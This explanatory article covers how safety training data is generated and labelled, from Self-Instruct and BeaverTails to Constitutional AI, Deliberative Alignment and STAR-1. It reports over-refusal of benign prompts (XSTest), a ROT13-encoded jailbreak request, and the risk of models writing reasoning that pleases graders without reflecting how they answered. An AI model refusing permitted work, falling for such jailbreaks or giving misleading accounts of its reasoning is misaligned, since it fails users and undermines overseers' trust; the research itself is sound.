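# Generating safety training data with language models: Self-Instruct, MSR-Align and written policies

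## What is safety training data, and which parts of it do people have to make?

Safety training data consists of example requests and answers that teach a language model how to handle risky requests. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text, much of it from the internet. This stage gives the model its fluency and most of its knowledge, but it does little to make the model decline a request for help with fraud, since the internet has plenty of text that explains how to commit it. Developers therefore train the model again on a much smaller set of examples that show the behaviour they want.

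People used to write or label nearly all of these examples, which is slow and costly work. Since 2022, researchers have increasingly used language models to do it. The models generate new examples from a few human-written ones or from a safety policy, a document that specifies which requests a model should refuse, answer, or answer with care.

A record in such a dataset may have four parts. In this made-up one the request is harmless, although it contains an alarming word.

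| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt | How do I kill a Python process that has frozen? |
| Reasoning | "Kill" is the usual programming word for stopping a program. Nobody can get hurt, so the policy calls for a normal answer. |
| Answer | Look up the process number with the command "ps", then type "kill" followed by that number. |
| Category label | Benign; shares a word with requests about violence |

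The prompt is the request the model receives. It counts as harmful if a good answer would decline it, and as benign if a good answer would help. The reasoning, or chain of thought, is text the model writes before its final answer; many datasets leave it out. Developers use the category label mostly to keep track of what the dataset covers. For example, they might notice that they have four thousand records about violence but only thirty about self-harm, and look for more about self-harm.

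### Three ways to train on the data

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce the recorded answer. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in the answer, training adjusts the model's weights to make that token more probable, given the prompt and the tokens before it. If the record includes reasoning, the model learns to produce that too. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used supervised fine-tuning for its InstructGPT models. Hired contractors wrote the answers to about 13,000 prompts.

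Preference data records which of two answers a person prefers. Suppose a second answer to the Python question reads "I'm sorry, I can't help with killing," and a person marks the first answer as better. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a separate model that gives any answer a numerical score. The usual formula turns the gap between two scores into a probability: P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit people's choices. Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings for 33,000 prompts.

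Reinforcement learning doesn't need recorded answers. The model writes its own answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The 31,000 prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used for this step had no human labels. Labellers still influence the result, because the reward model learned from their earlier choices. If they liked long apologies, the model will learn to apologise at length. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the method fits a model to the preferences of a particular group, mostly OpenAI's labellers and researchers, rather than to broader human values. Even so, raters preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger.

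### Four jobs for people

Making safety training data involves four human jobs: writing the rules, writing or collecting the prompts, writing the answers, and labelling or checking the results. It helps to consider them separately because a method can automate one and leave the others unchanged.

Rules have to be far more detailed than "be harmless". *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, an OpenAI paper by Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), splits them into a content policy, which defines the kinds of unsafe request, and a behaviour policy, which sets out the right response to each kind. For some requests, the model should apologise briefly and refuse. If someone asks for methods of self-harm, its refusal should also acknowledge their emotional state. It should comply when someone asks it to classify a text about harmful material. The paper's method saves a lot of human labelling,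 but it assumes that the relevant people have already debated and settled both policies.

The rules also keep changing. After the AI agent OpenClaw spread quickly in 2026, governments issued urgent safety policies for it before anyone had good training data for them. *PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents this as a typical case, in which a policy takes effect first and the training examples arrive late or never. When a rule changes, someone also has to find the examples that followed the old one and relabel or replace them.

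A company with customers can easily collect ordinary prompts from what they type. Harmful prompts are harder to get because somebody has to spend weeks writing, or at least reading, requests about suicide, terrorism and child abuse. Wu and colleagues point out that for new risks there may be hardly any real examples to collect.

In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) observed that people writing instruction data in general need creativity to invent tasks and expertise to solve them. In safety work, that expertise is often professional. For example, a well-meaning writer might advise a person who self-harms to hold an ice cube instead. In its September 2026 system card (a published test report) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic calls such substitutes clinically contested and counts it as progress that the newer model suggests them less often. The same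 document describes a model that declined to name a drug dose for injection and then explained how to make an injection safer. Anthropic graded deliberately strictly and flagged many answers of this type, including ones that discouraged drug use, but someone who works in harm reduction might well disagree with that grading.

Labelling errors can be hard to notice. In one experiment by Mu and colleagues, some annotators ranking answers about self-harm favoured those that gave the phone number of a US suicide hotline, which is no use to a person in another country. The instructions didn't cover this, so the annotators relied on their own experience. Annotators also disagree with one another, and *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) notes that researchers often respond by breaking one broad judgement into several narrow ones. Mu and colleagues did this with yes-or-no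 questions, such as whether an answer contains a short apology, and had a language model answer them. They still labelled 518 answers by hand to get the model's instructions right.

### Why the data needs harmless requests

A dataset made up only of harmful prompts and refusals would teach a model to refuse. The model might then refuse everything, which is perfectly safe and completely useless. Developers therefore need two measurements. The safety rate is the share of a model's answers to risky prompts that a judge calls safe. Over-refusal means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, and its rate is the share of benign prompts that the model declines. Take a test with 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts, and three imaginary models:

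| Model | Safe answers to harmful prompts | Refusals of benign prompts | Safety rate | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100 | 100 | 100% | 100% |
| Helps with everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Tells most of them apart | 94 | 3 | 94% | 3% |

Judged only by safety rate, the first model is better. An answer can also be safe without being a refusal, for instance if it leaves out the dangerous part or directs the person to better help.

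Over-refusal, where a model refuses safe requests, was a problem in 2023. For *XSTest* (2023), Röttger, Kirk and colleagues wrote 250 safe prompts that sound unsafe and 200 unsafe prompts that differ from them as little as possible. For example, "kill a Python process" becomes "kill a person". Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's request), fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. It did worst on dangerous words in a safe setting, such as building a weapon in the video game Minecraft, where it fully refused 24 of 25 prompts. A model from Mistral refused almost none of the safe prompts but complied with even the most unsafe ones.

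Röttger and colleagues attribute the refusals to oversensitivity to particular words. Training data can teach a model this oversensitivity if a word like "kill" appears only in prompts that end in a refusal, because the model learns to associate the word itself with refusing. Benign prompts that contain the same words break that association, which is why Mu and colleagues include borderline requests that deserve an answer in their training prompts.

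Recent models do much better, though there is still a slight trade-off between the two measures. In Anthropic's tests without a system prompt, Claude Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 94.67% of harmful prompts and refused no benign ones. With the system prompt from Anthropic's consumer product, it gave harmless responses to 99.53% of harmful prompts and refused 0.34% of benign ones. These prompts differ from XSTest's, so the results do not show how much has changed since Llama 2. Tests have also become harder. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) extends XSTest to 580 prompts and adds a second test in which the innocent context emerges over several turns of conversation.

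### A dataset that people labelled

*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) documents in unusual detail the work of labelling safety data by hand. The dataset, from Peking University, covers 16,851 prompts and 99,734 distinct prompt-answer pairs. The paper leads with a larger figure, 333,963, which is the number of judgements, since an average of about three people judged each pair.

The prompts came mostly from an earlier project, in which people had written provocative and deceptive questions to make a model misbehave (researchers call this red-teaming). Alpaca-7B, a small language model with little safety training, wrote several answers to each. Annotators first checked each question-answer pair against 14 categories of harm, including hate speech, privacy violation, self-harm and child abuse. A pair counted as safe only if it passed all 14, and a little over 55% failed. Under the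 annotation guide, a wrong account of what happened on January 6 counted as safe because the error had no bearing on safety, law or morality, but telling someone that it is fine to eat 4,000 milligrams of salt counted as unsafe.

Next the annotators ranked the answers to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A detailed recipe for methamphetamine would rank first for helpfulness and last for harmlessness. This produced 361,903 comparisons of each kind. Ranking the two qualities separately seems to have helped. GPT-4 judged a model trained on the separate rankings more harmless than the original Alpaca-7B in 83% of comparisons, against 69% for a model trained on a single blended ranking. The two models also used different training algorithms, so the separate rankings may not explain the whole gap.

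Getting usable labels took months. A data company recruited about 200 candidates, and 70 passed a test that required 90% agreement with the researchers' answers. The researchers then rejected every batch the company had checked in the first two weeks. At the time, annotators judged safety and ranked answers in a single step, and they disagreed with the researchers about what counts as a harmless reply to a harmful question. Splitting the task into two stages, with a yes-or-no question for each category, raised agreement by about 15%. Over two months, agreement with the researchers rose from 60–70% to 88–92%.

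The annotators agreed with each other less often. They gave the same safe-or-unsafe verdict 82% of the time but agreed on which of two answers was less harmful only 61% of the time, when chance alone would give 50%. In XSTest, the annotators agreed on at least 93% of responses for every model. They were three of the paper's own authors, which helps, but they also had an easier question, because it is much easier to tell whether a model has refused than how harmful its answer is. Ji and colleagues add that their annotators had similar cultural backgrounds and that some categories, including child abuse, had too few examples.

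Even for this human-labelled dataset, a model did one of the four jobs, writing the answers. A model that does this is called the generator, or the teacher when another model learns from its answers. The student is the model that trains on the generated data. A judge is a model that scores generated examples, or a trained model's answers, in place of a human, as GPT-4 did when it compared the models above. One model can fill more than one of these roles.

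Self-Instruct used GPT-3 to generate training data, then fine-tuned GPT-3 on that data. Wang and colleagues wanted the model to follow instructions of every kind, and they started from 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written. The method was not designed for safety and had no policy or rule about what to refuse. Researchers later used generated instructions for safety. In PolicyAlign, Wu and colleagues have a strong model read a safety policy and write requests that would violate it, without any human-written examples to start from.

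## How does Self-Instruct turn 175 written tasks into 52,000?

Self-Instruct is a loop. A language model reads a few existing tasks and writes new ones, a program throws out those too similar to old ones, and the rest join the pool that supplies the next examples. Wang and colleagues ran this loop on the original GPT-3, which had only learned to continue text, so each prompt had to look like an unfinished document whose natural continuation was the data they wanted.

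The pool starts with 175 examples, called seed tasks. Each task has an instruction, such as "Sort the given list ascendingly", and at least one instance, meaning an input (a list of numbers) and the correct output (the same numbers in order). Some instructions need no input. Of the seed tasks, 25 are classification tasks, where the answer has to come from a short list of labels, such as "positive" or "negative". The method treats these differently.

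### One round of the loop

A program picks eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two by GPT-3 in earlier rounds. It lists them as Task 1 to Task 8 under the line "Come up with a series of tasks:" and ends the document with "Task 9:". GPT-3 continues the list until the program cuts it off at Task 16, so one request yields at most seven new instructions. The two generated examples add variety, and the six human ones presumably stop the list from drifting as the pool fills with GPT-3's output.

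GPT-3 then labels each new instruction as a classification task or not. The prompt contains 31 seed instructions, each followed by the question "Is it classification?" and a yes or no answer, and ends with the new instruction and the same question.

If the instruction is not a classification task, GPT-3 writes the input first and then the output. The prompt contains several complete tasks as examples, followed by the new instruction. Given an instruction to list the countries in a paragraph, GPT-3 would write a paragraph and then list the countries in it.

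Writing the input first works badly for classification. When the task was to detect grammar errors, GPT-3 usually wrote a sentence without any. If nine out of ten examples have no errors, a student model can be right 90% of the time by always answering "no errors", without learning any grammar. Wang and colleagues therefore reversed the order for classification tasks. GPT-3 first writes the possible labels and then an input to fit each one, so it has to write both faulty and correct sentences. This helped, but they still list unbalanced labels among the method's problems. Safety data could become skewed in the same way if a generator wrote requests first and sorted them into harmful and benign afterwards.

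Finally, the program filters the results, though it doesn't check whether the answers are correct. It drops instructions that mention images or graphs, which GPT-3 couldn't process, and instructions that are very long or very short. It also removes outputs that only repeat the input, and instances that have the same input but different outputs.

### The similarity filter

A new instruction enters the pool only if its ROUGE-L score against every instruction already there is below 0.7. Lin, in *ROUGE*, introduced this measure for comparing automatic summaries with human ones. It uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with or without other words in between. Dividing its length by the length of one text gives recall, and dividing it by the length of the other gives precision. If the two count equally, the score simplifies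 to:

ROUGE-L = 2 × (length of the common subsequence) / (words in the first text + words in the second)

Identical texts score 1, and texts with no word in common score 0. Here are three made-up comparisons:

| Already in the pool | New instruction | Shared words in order | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a short poem about the sea | Write a short story about the sea | 6 | 12/14 = 0.86 | Rejected |
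| Write a short poem about the sea | Compose some verses on the ocean | 1 ("the") | 2/13 = 0.15 | Accepted |
| How do I kill a Python process? | How do I kill a person? | 5 | 10/13 = 0.77 | Rejected |

The filter compares wording using ROUGE-L, which is only a rough guide to what a task asks for. It can reject a request for a story because the pool already has a similarly worded request for a poem, then accept a second request for a poem because it is worded differently. Wang and colleagues also used ROUGE-L to show that many generated instructions overlap little with the seeds, so their evidence of variety has the same weakness.

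The third comparison matters most for safety data, which needs contrasting pairs like this one. A 0.7 threshold would tend to keep whichever request came first and discard the other, so anyone using Self-Instruct to generate safety data would have to change the filter.

### What GPT-3 produced

The loop produced 52,445 instructions, about 300 for every seed, and 82,439 instances. It cost a few hundred dollars in fees. The instructions average 16 words and the outputs 19.

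One of the paper's authors checked a random sample of 200 instructions, with one instance each. Of these, 92% described a valid task, 79% had a suitable input, and 58% had a correct and acceptable output, so GPT-3 was evidently much better at writing tasks than at completing them. Only 54% met all three criteria.

Some of the errors are absurd. For "What is your salary?" GPT-3 wrote Python code that looks up a salary. Its answer to another instruction, "The house on fire! go!", was to fetch a pan from the kitchen, fill it at the tap and put the fire out. The checker marked both answers as wrong but was not especially strict, and it passed an example that explains how to tie shoelaces by wrapping the lace around the shoe several times and tucking in the end.

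### What training on the data achieved

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on all of this data, including the errors. They tested it on 119 unfamiliar tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a large collection of language tasks with human-written instructions. They used ROUGE-L again, this time on a scale from 0 to 100, to measure how closely the model's answers matched the reference answers.

| Model | Score |
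|---|---|
| GPT-3 without further training | 6.8 |
| GPT-3 trained on T0 data, made by people from existing datasets | 37.9 |
| GPT-3 trained on its own Self-Instruct data | 39.9 |
| InstructGPT-001, trained by OpenAI on human demonstrations | 40.8 |
| GPT-3 trained on Super-NaturalInstructions' own training tasks | 49.5 |
| GPT-3 trained on Self-Instruct data and those tasks | 51.6 |

These results were remarkable in 2022 because a model had nearly matched an early InstructGPT by training on text it had written itself. The starting score of 6.8 makes the gain look larger than it was, though. GPT-3 often produced irrelevant or repetitive text and failed to stop after answering, so part of the 33-point improvement probably came from learning to answer once and stop.

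Two authors also graded answers to 252 new instructions for more everyday tasks, such as writing emails and planning trips. If answers with minor flaws count as acceptable, the Self-Instruct model was 5% behind InstructGPT-001. Later versions of InstructGPT did clearly better than both.

Performance on the everyday instructions almost levelled off after about 16,000 generated instructions, and on Super-NaturalInstructions it did so after a few hundred. Improving the answers helped more than adding data. Wang and colleagues had InstructGPT-003, the best general-purpose model available to them, rewrite every output while keeping the instructions and inputs. A GPT-3 trained on the rewritten data did 10% better than one trained on the original data.

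### Why did data with so many errors help?

The most likely explanation is that GPT-3 mostly needed to learn what an answer looks like. A training example that wrongly gives Sydney as the capital of Australia still shows that a question calls for a short, direct answer. A model already trained on thousands of mentions of Canberra doesn't need this example to learn the capital.

Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, measured how much of the gain comes from format. They trained a model with 770 million parameters on tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions and tested it on unfamiliar classification tasks. With just one training example per task, the share of answers that were permitted labels rose from 27% to 97%, and the share that were exactly correct rose from 13% to 43%. Picking a permitted label at random gets 42.6%, so nearly all of the early gain in accuracy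 could have come from learning which answers were allowed. With 200 examples per task, accuracy reached 52%, so the model did eventually learn something about the tasks themselves.

Kung and Peng also put a worked example with the right format but an incorrect answer into each training prompt. With up to 50 training examples per task, this made almost no difference. The model still learned to reproduce correct answers, so this is weaker evidence than it may seem.

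*Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, 2024) trained models only on answers, without the instructions, and they still learned to follow instructions. Models trained on one narrow task also learned to follow other instructions. For example, models trained on poetry could write a recipe when asked. This suggests that models gain most of this ability in pretraining and that a little further training of almost any kind brings it out.

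Safety training can't rely on this. A refusal and a set of instructions for committing fraud are both well-formed answers, and a model has to learn which requests to refuse. An example that makes the wrong choice still teaches the format, but it also trains the model to make that choice. A model that learned only that it should either help or refuse, and chose at random, would have a safety rate of 50% and an over-refusal rate of 50%. Random errors in the data might partly cancel out, as long as the right choice remained the more common one for each kind of request. But a generator's errors are often systematic, for instance if it refuses every request containing the word "kill", and collecting more of its answers doesn't correct them.

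None of these experiments used safety data, so this conclusion is an inference. Ordinary instruction data gives it some support, because content errors cause harm there too. One sign of this is the 10% gain from rewritten outputs. Another is that *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (2024) traces a fine-tuned model's false statements back to particular training examples.

Self-Instruct has no rule about what to refuse, and this shows even in its seed tasks. One of them is "Return the SSN number for the person", which could mean finding a US Social Security number in a form or giving out someone's private data. The pipeline treats it like any other task. Self-Instruct does warn that the loop could amplify social biases.

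### From self-training to learning from a stronger model

In the original method, GPT-3 was both the generator and the student. Other researchers almost immediately began using different models for the two roles. In the same month, *Unnatural Instructions* (Honovich, Scialom and colleagues, 2022) described a similar method with only 15 seed examples, in five sets of three. The generator, text-davinci-002, was given three examples and wrote a fourth. It wrote instructions and inputs with a lot of randomness, for variety, and then wrote each output by always choosing the most likely next word, for accuracy. This produced 68,478 examples, which grew to 240,670 when a model rephrased the instructions.

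The data was about as noisy as Wang and colleagues', with 56.5% of a sample of 200 examples correct. A student model trained on 64,000 of the examples scored slightly lower than one trained on 64,000 human-made examples on a test from the same source as the human-made data (51.9 against 54.0). It scored higher on LMentry, a test of basic language abilities (42.0 against 34.6).

The important difference lay in the generator. OpenAI had already trained text-davinci-002 to follow instructions, so the 15 seeds greatly understate the human work behind the data. Honovich and colleagues tested how much this mattered by swapping in the original GPT-3 and training students on 2,000 examples each:

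| Wrote the instructions and inputs | Wrote the outputs | Student's score |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-002 | 48.7 |
| Original GPT-3 | text-davinci-002 | 44.2 |
| Original GPT-3 | Original GPT-3 | 4.1 |

The original GPT-3 could invent tasks quite well, but its answers were useless as training data. They often began correctly and then ran on into repetition. Self-Instruct got usable answers from the same model, probably because its prompts included complete worked examples and its program cut off the output as soon as GPT-3 began a new task. Honovich and colleagues, by contrast, gave the generator no worked examples at the answering stage.

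Stanford's *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) made learning from a stronger model popular. It took the same 175 seeds, had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 generate 52,000 examples, and trained Meta's much smaller LLaMA 7B on them. Stanford's project page lists several simplifications of Self-Instruct. The generator wrote 20 instructions at a time and one instance for each, and Alpaca dropped the separate treatment of classification tasks, which had protected against skewed labels.

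Five of the student authors compared Alpaca's answers with those of text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. The result surprised Taori and colleagues, who cautioned that the test was small. Alpaca's answers were also short, a tendency it acquired from text-davinci-003, and it got facts wrong more often than text-davinci-003 did. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, though the city lost that status in 1974.

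Alpaca lacked adequate safety measures, and Stanford soon took down the public demo, partly because its content filters were not good enough. Alpaca also wrote the answers in BeaverTails, most of which were unsafe. Training on tens of thousands of generated instructions had made it helpful but had not taught it when to decline. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*, a paper from the same spring, extended Self-Instruct to adversarial prompts.

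People now often use the name "Self-Instruct" for what Alpaca did. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), for example, describes it as training smaller open models on data from a stronger proprietary one. A model trained on its own answers can become better organised, but it has no new source of knowledge. A model trained on a stronger model's answers can gain new knowledge, including the stronger model's judgement about what to refuse, but it can also pick up that model's mistakes.

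### Instruction generation in 2025 and 2026

Plain Self-Instruct does little for current models. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used it as a baseline on Qwen-3-4B-Instruct, a small model that already follows instructions. The model's average on four reasoning tests rose from 71.10 to 71.45, even though a stronger model had checked the answers. Human-written data raised it to 71.92. GPT-3 gained much more, though on different tests. This difference would be expected if GPT-3 mostly learned format, which a current model already knows. Luo and colleagues also found that self-generated data can strengthen what a model is already good at and weaken what it is bad at. Without guidance, a model tends to write more of the tasks it can already do. Their method first looks for a model's weak skills and then generates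 tasks for those, which raised the average to 72.86.

Newer methods put more work into each example. In Meta's *CoT-Self-Instruct* (Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025), the generator reads two seed prompts, reasons about what they have in common, makes a plan and then writes a new prompt. On maths and science questions, student models trained on 5,000 examples averaged 53.0% with this method and 42.7% with the standard one. Keeping the standard method's questions and letting the generator reason only about the answers closed about two thirds of that gap, so most of the benefit came from better answers.

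Yu and colleagues also filter for correctness, which the 2022 method did not. The generator solves each new problem several times, and they keep the example only if the most common solution matches the answer the generator first wrote. This cut the 5,000 examples to 2,926 and raised the average to 57.2%. The check works only for questions with one definite answer. For open-ended requests, Yu and colleagues generate only the prompts, and a reward model scores the student's own answers during training. The resulting models had an average win rate of 53.9%, compared with 46.8% for models trained on real users' prompts. Safety prompts are mostly open-ended too, so they would also depend on a judge or reward model.

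*Autodata* (2026), also from Meta, uses an AI agent to run the whole loop. The agent generates data, inspects it, tests how well it works and revises its method for generating more, and further training can make the agent better at this job. Other methods use no seed examples. *DS$^2$-Instruct* (2026), for example, starts from keywords for a specialised field and generates instructions at several levels of difficulty.

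Variety is still a problem. *Self-Study Reconsidered* (2026) finds that when models write questions about a document, the first questions cover much of the text, but later ones return to the same prominent passages, even with different starting prompts. The model that answers the questions also tends to obey anything in the document that looks like an instruction, such as a template for refusals.

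Some researchers get variety from human writing instead. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, took texts from the web and had a model write the instruction that each text would answer. Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026), in *FineInstructions*, turned real users' queries into about 18 million templates, matched these to documents, and produced over a billion question-answer pairs, with at least 80% of each answer copied from its document. This dataset is large enough to train a model from scratch on instructions alone. *It's All Training* (2026) likewise builds instruction following into an entirely synthetic pretraining dataset, with no separate stage afterwards.

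Patel and colleagues ran the queries through a moderation tool and removed the harmful ones before making their templates. This is sensible for a general dataset, but it leaves a model with few examples of requests it should decline.

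## How does a written policy become training answers?

Safety data must include the harmful requests that Patel and colleagues filtered out, and answers that follow a rule for handling them. If the rule is written down, a model can read it and write the answers. Anthropic published an early and influential method of this kind, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), in the same month as Self-Instruct.

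### Constitutional AI

Bai and colleagues wanted to train a harmless assistant without having people label harmful answers. They started with a model trained only to be helpful, which would assist with almost any request, and gave it prompts that crowdworkers had written to elicit harmful answers. In the paper's example, a user wants help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends a fictional app called VeryEasyHack. A program then instructs the model to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer. The model writes a critique, noting that the hack would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. It is then instructed to rewrite the answer, and this time it advises against the hack and warns of legal trouble.

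The model can revise an answer several times, each time using one of about ten principles, chosen at random. Bai and colleagues then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the original requests and the rewritten answers. The rewrites were more harmless when the model critiqued the answer first.

In the next stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. Another model receives both answers and one of the principles, then picks the answer that fits the principle better. These choices replace human judgements of harmlessness, but people still supply the judgements of helpfulness. A reward model is trained on both sets of choices and then used to train the fine-tuned model by reinforcement learning.

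Crowdworkers rated the resulting models less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels for harm. The comparison slightly favours the new method, because the crowdworkers were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. Earlier crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers, so the older models learned to be evasive.

Ten principles are also much easier to inspect than tens of thousands of labels, and changing them doesn't require a new round of labelling. Bai and colleagues say they chose theirs in a fairly ad hoc way and think a wider group of people should write such lists in future.

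A finished training record contains the wifi question and the rewritten answer, but not the principle or the critique. The student therefore has to learn the rule from many such answers.

### Deliberative Alignment

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that puts the policy into the training data. OpenAI developed the method for its o-series of reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. If the generator quotes the relevant rule in this chain of thought, a student trained on that reasoning learns the rule along with the answer.

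OpenAI starts with written policies, a set of prompts sorted by type of risk, and a reasoning model that has had no safety training. The table shows one made-up record at each step.

| Step | The record |
|---|---|
| A prompt arrives with its category | "How do I get onto my neighbour's wifi?" Category: illegal activity |
| A program puts that category's policy in the system prompt | Rule 1: Refuse to help anyone enter a network without the owner's permission. Rule 2: Help people regain access to their own network. |
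| The generator writes its reasoning | "The network belongs to someone else, and the user doesn't mention permission. The policy says to refuse help with entering a network without the owner's permission. I can suggest asking." |
| The generator writes its answer | "I can't help you get in without their permission, but you could ask them for a guest password." |
| A judge scores the record with the policy in view | High score, so the record stays |
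| The program deletes the policy | Only the prompt, reasoning and answer remain |

OpenAI then fine-tunes the model on the remaining records. The trained model should recall the rule and apply it when asked a similar question, even though its system prompt no longer contains the policy. It can only learn the parts of the policy that the generator wrote down. Rule 2 doesn't appear in this record's reasoning, so the model would have to learn it from other records.

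Leaving the policy in the system prompt permanently would be simpler, but a comprehensive policy makes every prompt long and slow to process, and the model may still overlook the instruction that matters (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026, *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*). The paper's experiments address a different question, why some teachers pass on safe behaviour better than others. During data generation, the program can keep the prompt short by including only the policy for the relevant category.

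### Context distillation in symbols

Deleting the instructions and training on the answers is called context distillation. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) introduced it as a way to give a model the benefit of a long prompt without having to include it every time.

Training a model on the text of the instructions doesn't have the same effect as putting them in its prompt. In the paper's example, a model predicts 64 next when its prompt contains a list of the numbers from 1 to 63, but fine-tuning on that list teaches it that such lists exist without leading it to begin its next text with 64. Similarly, a model trained on the text of a policy might be able to recite it without following it.

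Let x be a prompt, π the policy for its category, and y everything the generator writes, so y includes both the reasoning and the answer. The generator's probability of writing y is p(y | π, x), because it sees the policy and the prompt. The student's is q(y | x), because it sees only the prompt. In this notation, the loss given in *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* (2023) is:

Loss = average over prompts x of D( p(y | π, x) ‖ q(y | x) )

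D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the generator's:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log p(y) − Σ p(y) log q(y), summed over all possible outputs y

The divergence is zero when the two distributions match. The first sum depends only on the generator, so training can reduce the divergence only by making the second sum larger, which means giving a higher probability to the outputs the generator tends to write. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the generator's records does this, so context distillation needs no special algorithm.

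Suppose the generator, given the policy, refuses the wifi request 90% of the time and helps 10% of the time, while the untrained student refuses 30% and helps 70%. If these are the only two outputs, the divergence in natural logarithms is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.3) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.7), or about 0.79. It falls to zero when the student also refuses 90% of the time.

The judge changes what the student learns by filtering the generator's answers. If the policy requires refusal and the judge discards every record in which the generator helped, only refusals remain, and the student learns to refuse 100% of the time. The student can therefore follow the policy more consistently than the generator did. But if the judge misapplies a rule, it discards the correct answers and the student learns from the wrong ones.

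*Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) describes a more general version, in which the student can have a different prompt from the generator's and train on a selected part of the generator's output. Constitutional AI's first stage fits this description if the selected part is the final rewrite. In Deliberative Alignment, the student also trains on the reasoning.

### Reinforcement learning and OpenAI's results

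After fine-tuning, OpenAI applies reinforcement learning. The model answers more prompts without seeing the policy, and a reward model that does see it scores the answers. According to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec*, OpenAI selects for good reasoning only during fine-tuning and avoids doing so during reinforcement learning. Otherwise the model might learn to write reasoning that looks good to the grader, even if it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. The post compares this to a history teacher who graded pupils' reflections on how they did their homework, which led pupils who had used Wikipedia to write about seeking out novel primary sources.

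OpenAI's main example is a jailbreak, a prompt worded to make a model give an answer it was trained to refuse. The user asks for an untraceable way to take payments for a porn site, so that the police can't find them. They write the question in ROT13, a simple cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places, and tell the model not to print the decoded text. o1 decodes the message in its chain of thought, notices the attempt to avoid the police, checks this against the policy and concludes that the user is tricking it. It then gives a one-line refusal.

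In OpenAI's tests, o1 balanced resisting jailbreaks and answering XSTest's safe prompts better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 1.5 Pro. These were finished products that differed in far more than their safety data, and only o1 reasoned at length before answering. The result shows that o1's methods worked together, but not how much the policy-grounded data contributed.

In *On Deliberative Alignment*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the method works well for everyday safety but would be frightening as a company's main alignment strategy. The model helps write its own training data and judges its own outputs, so an early mistake could become entrenched and grow. OpenAI checks the finished model against human evaluations, but these only catch problems that people can recognise. Mowshowitz also notes that the jailbreaks in the tests were designed for models that don't reason about a policy, and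 expects people to invent new ones.

### STAR-1, an open version

OpenAI kept its policies and data private. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *STAR-1*, built a small public dataset along similar lines, with supervised fine-tuning only. (MSR-Align, a dataset from the same year for models that take images as well as text, adapts the same idea.) Most of the work went into throwing records away:

| Stage | Records left |
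|---|---|
| Prompts collected from 18 existing datasets | 529,816 |
| After removing duplicates | 40,961 |
| After keeping only records with full marks | 2,368 |
| After balancing sources and categories | 1,000 |

People wrote some of the prompts, models generated others, and the rest were filled-in templates. WildJailbreak supplied 261,000 and BeaverTails 185,100, together over four fifths of the total. BeaverTails has only 16,851 distinct prompts, so most of its entries must have been repeats.

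Three filters removed duplicate prompts. The first checked for shared runs of five to eight words, the second compared vocabulary, giving more weight to rare words, and the third compared meaning, using a small model that turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The third can catch a reworded request that would get past Self-Instruct's ROUGE-L filter. Wang, Tu and colleagues also removed prompts that resembled those they planned to use for testing.

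GPT-4o then sorted the prompts into eight categories: harassment and hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm, crime, misinformation, privacy, and intellectual property. Prompts that fitted none of these went into "Other", which Wang, Tu and colleagues left out. It contained both harmless and borderline prompts, such as political controversies that countries handle differently. They wanted only requests that almost anyone would call harmful. This choice made the answers easier to judge but later caused over-refusal.

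The researchers wrote a policy for each category, based on the published usage policies of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. Each policy has an objective and a list of rules that give the right response to each kind of request. The researchers gave each prompt, along with the policies for its categories, to DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, which wrote the reasoning and the answer. They told R1 to cite the relevant passages, ignore the rest, and decide whether to refuse, help safely or comply fully. They also told it to think of the policies "as your memory, not as input from the user", because the policies were later removed from the training records and reasoning that referred to "the document above" would no longer make sense.

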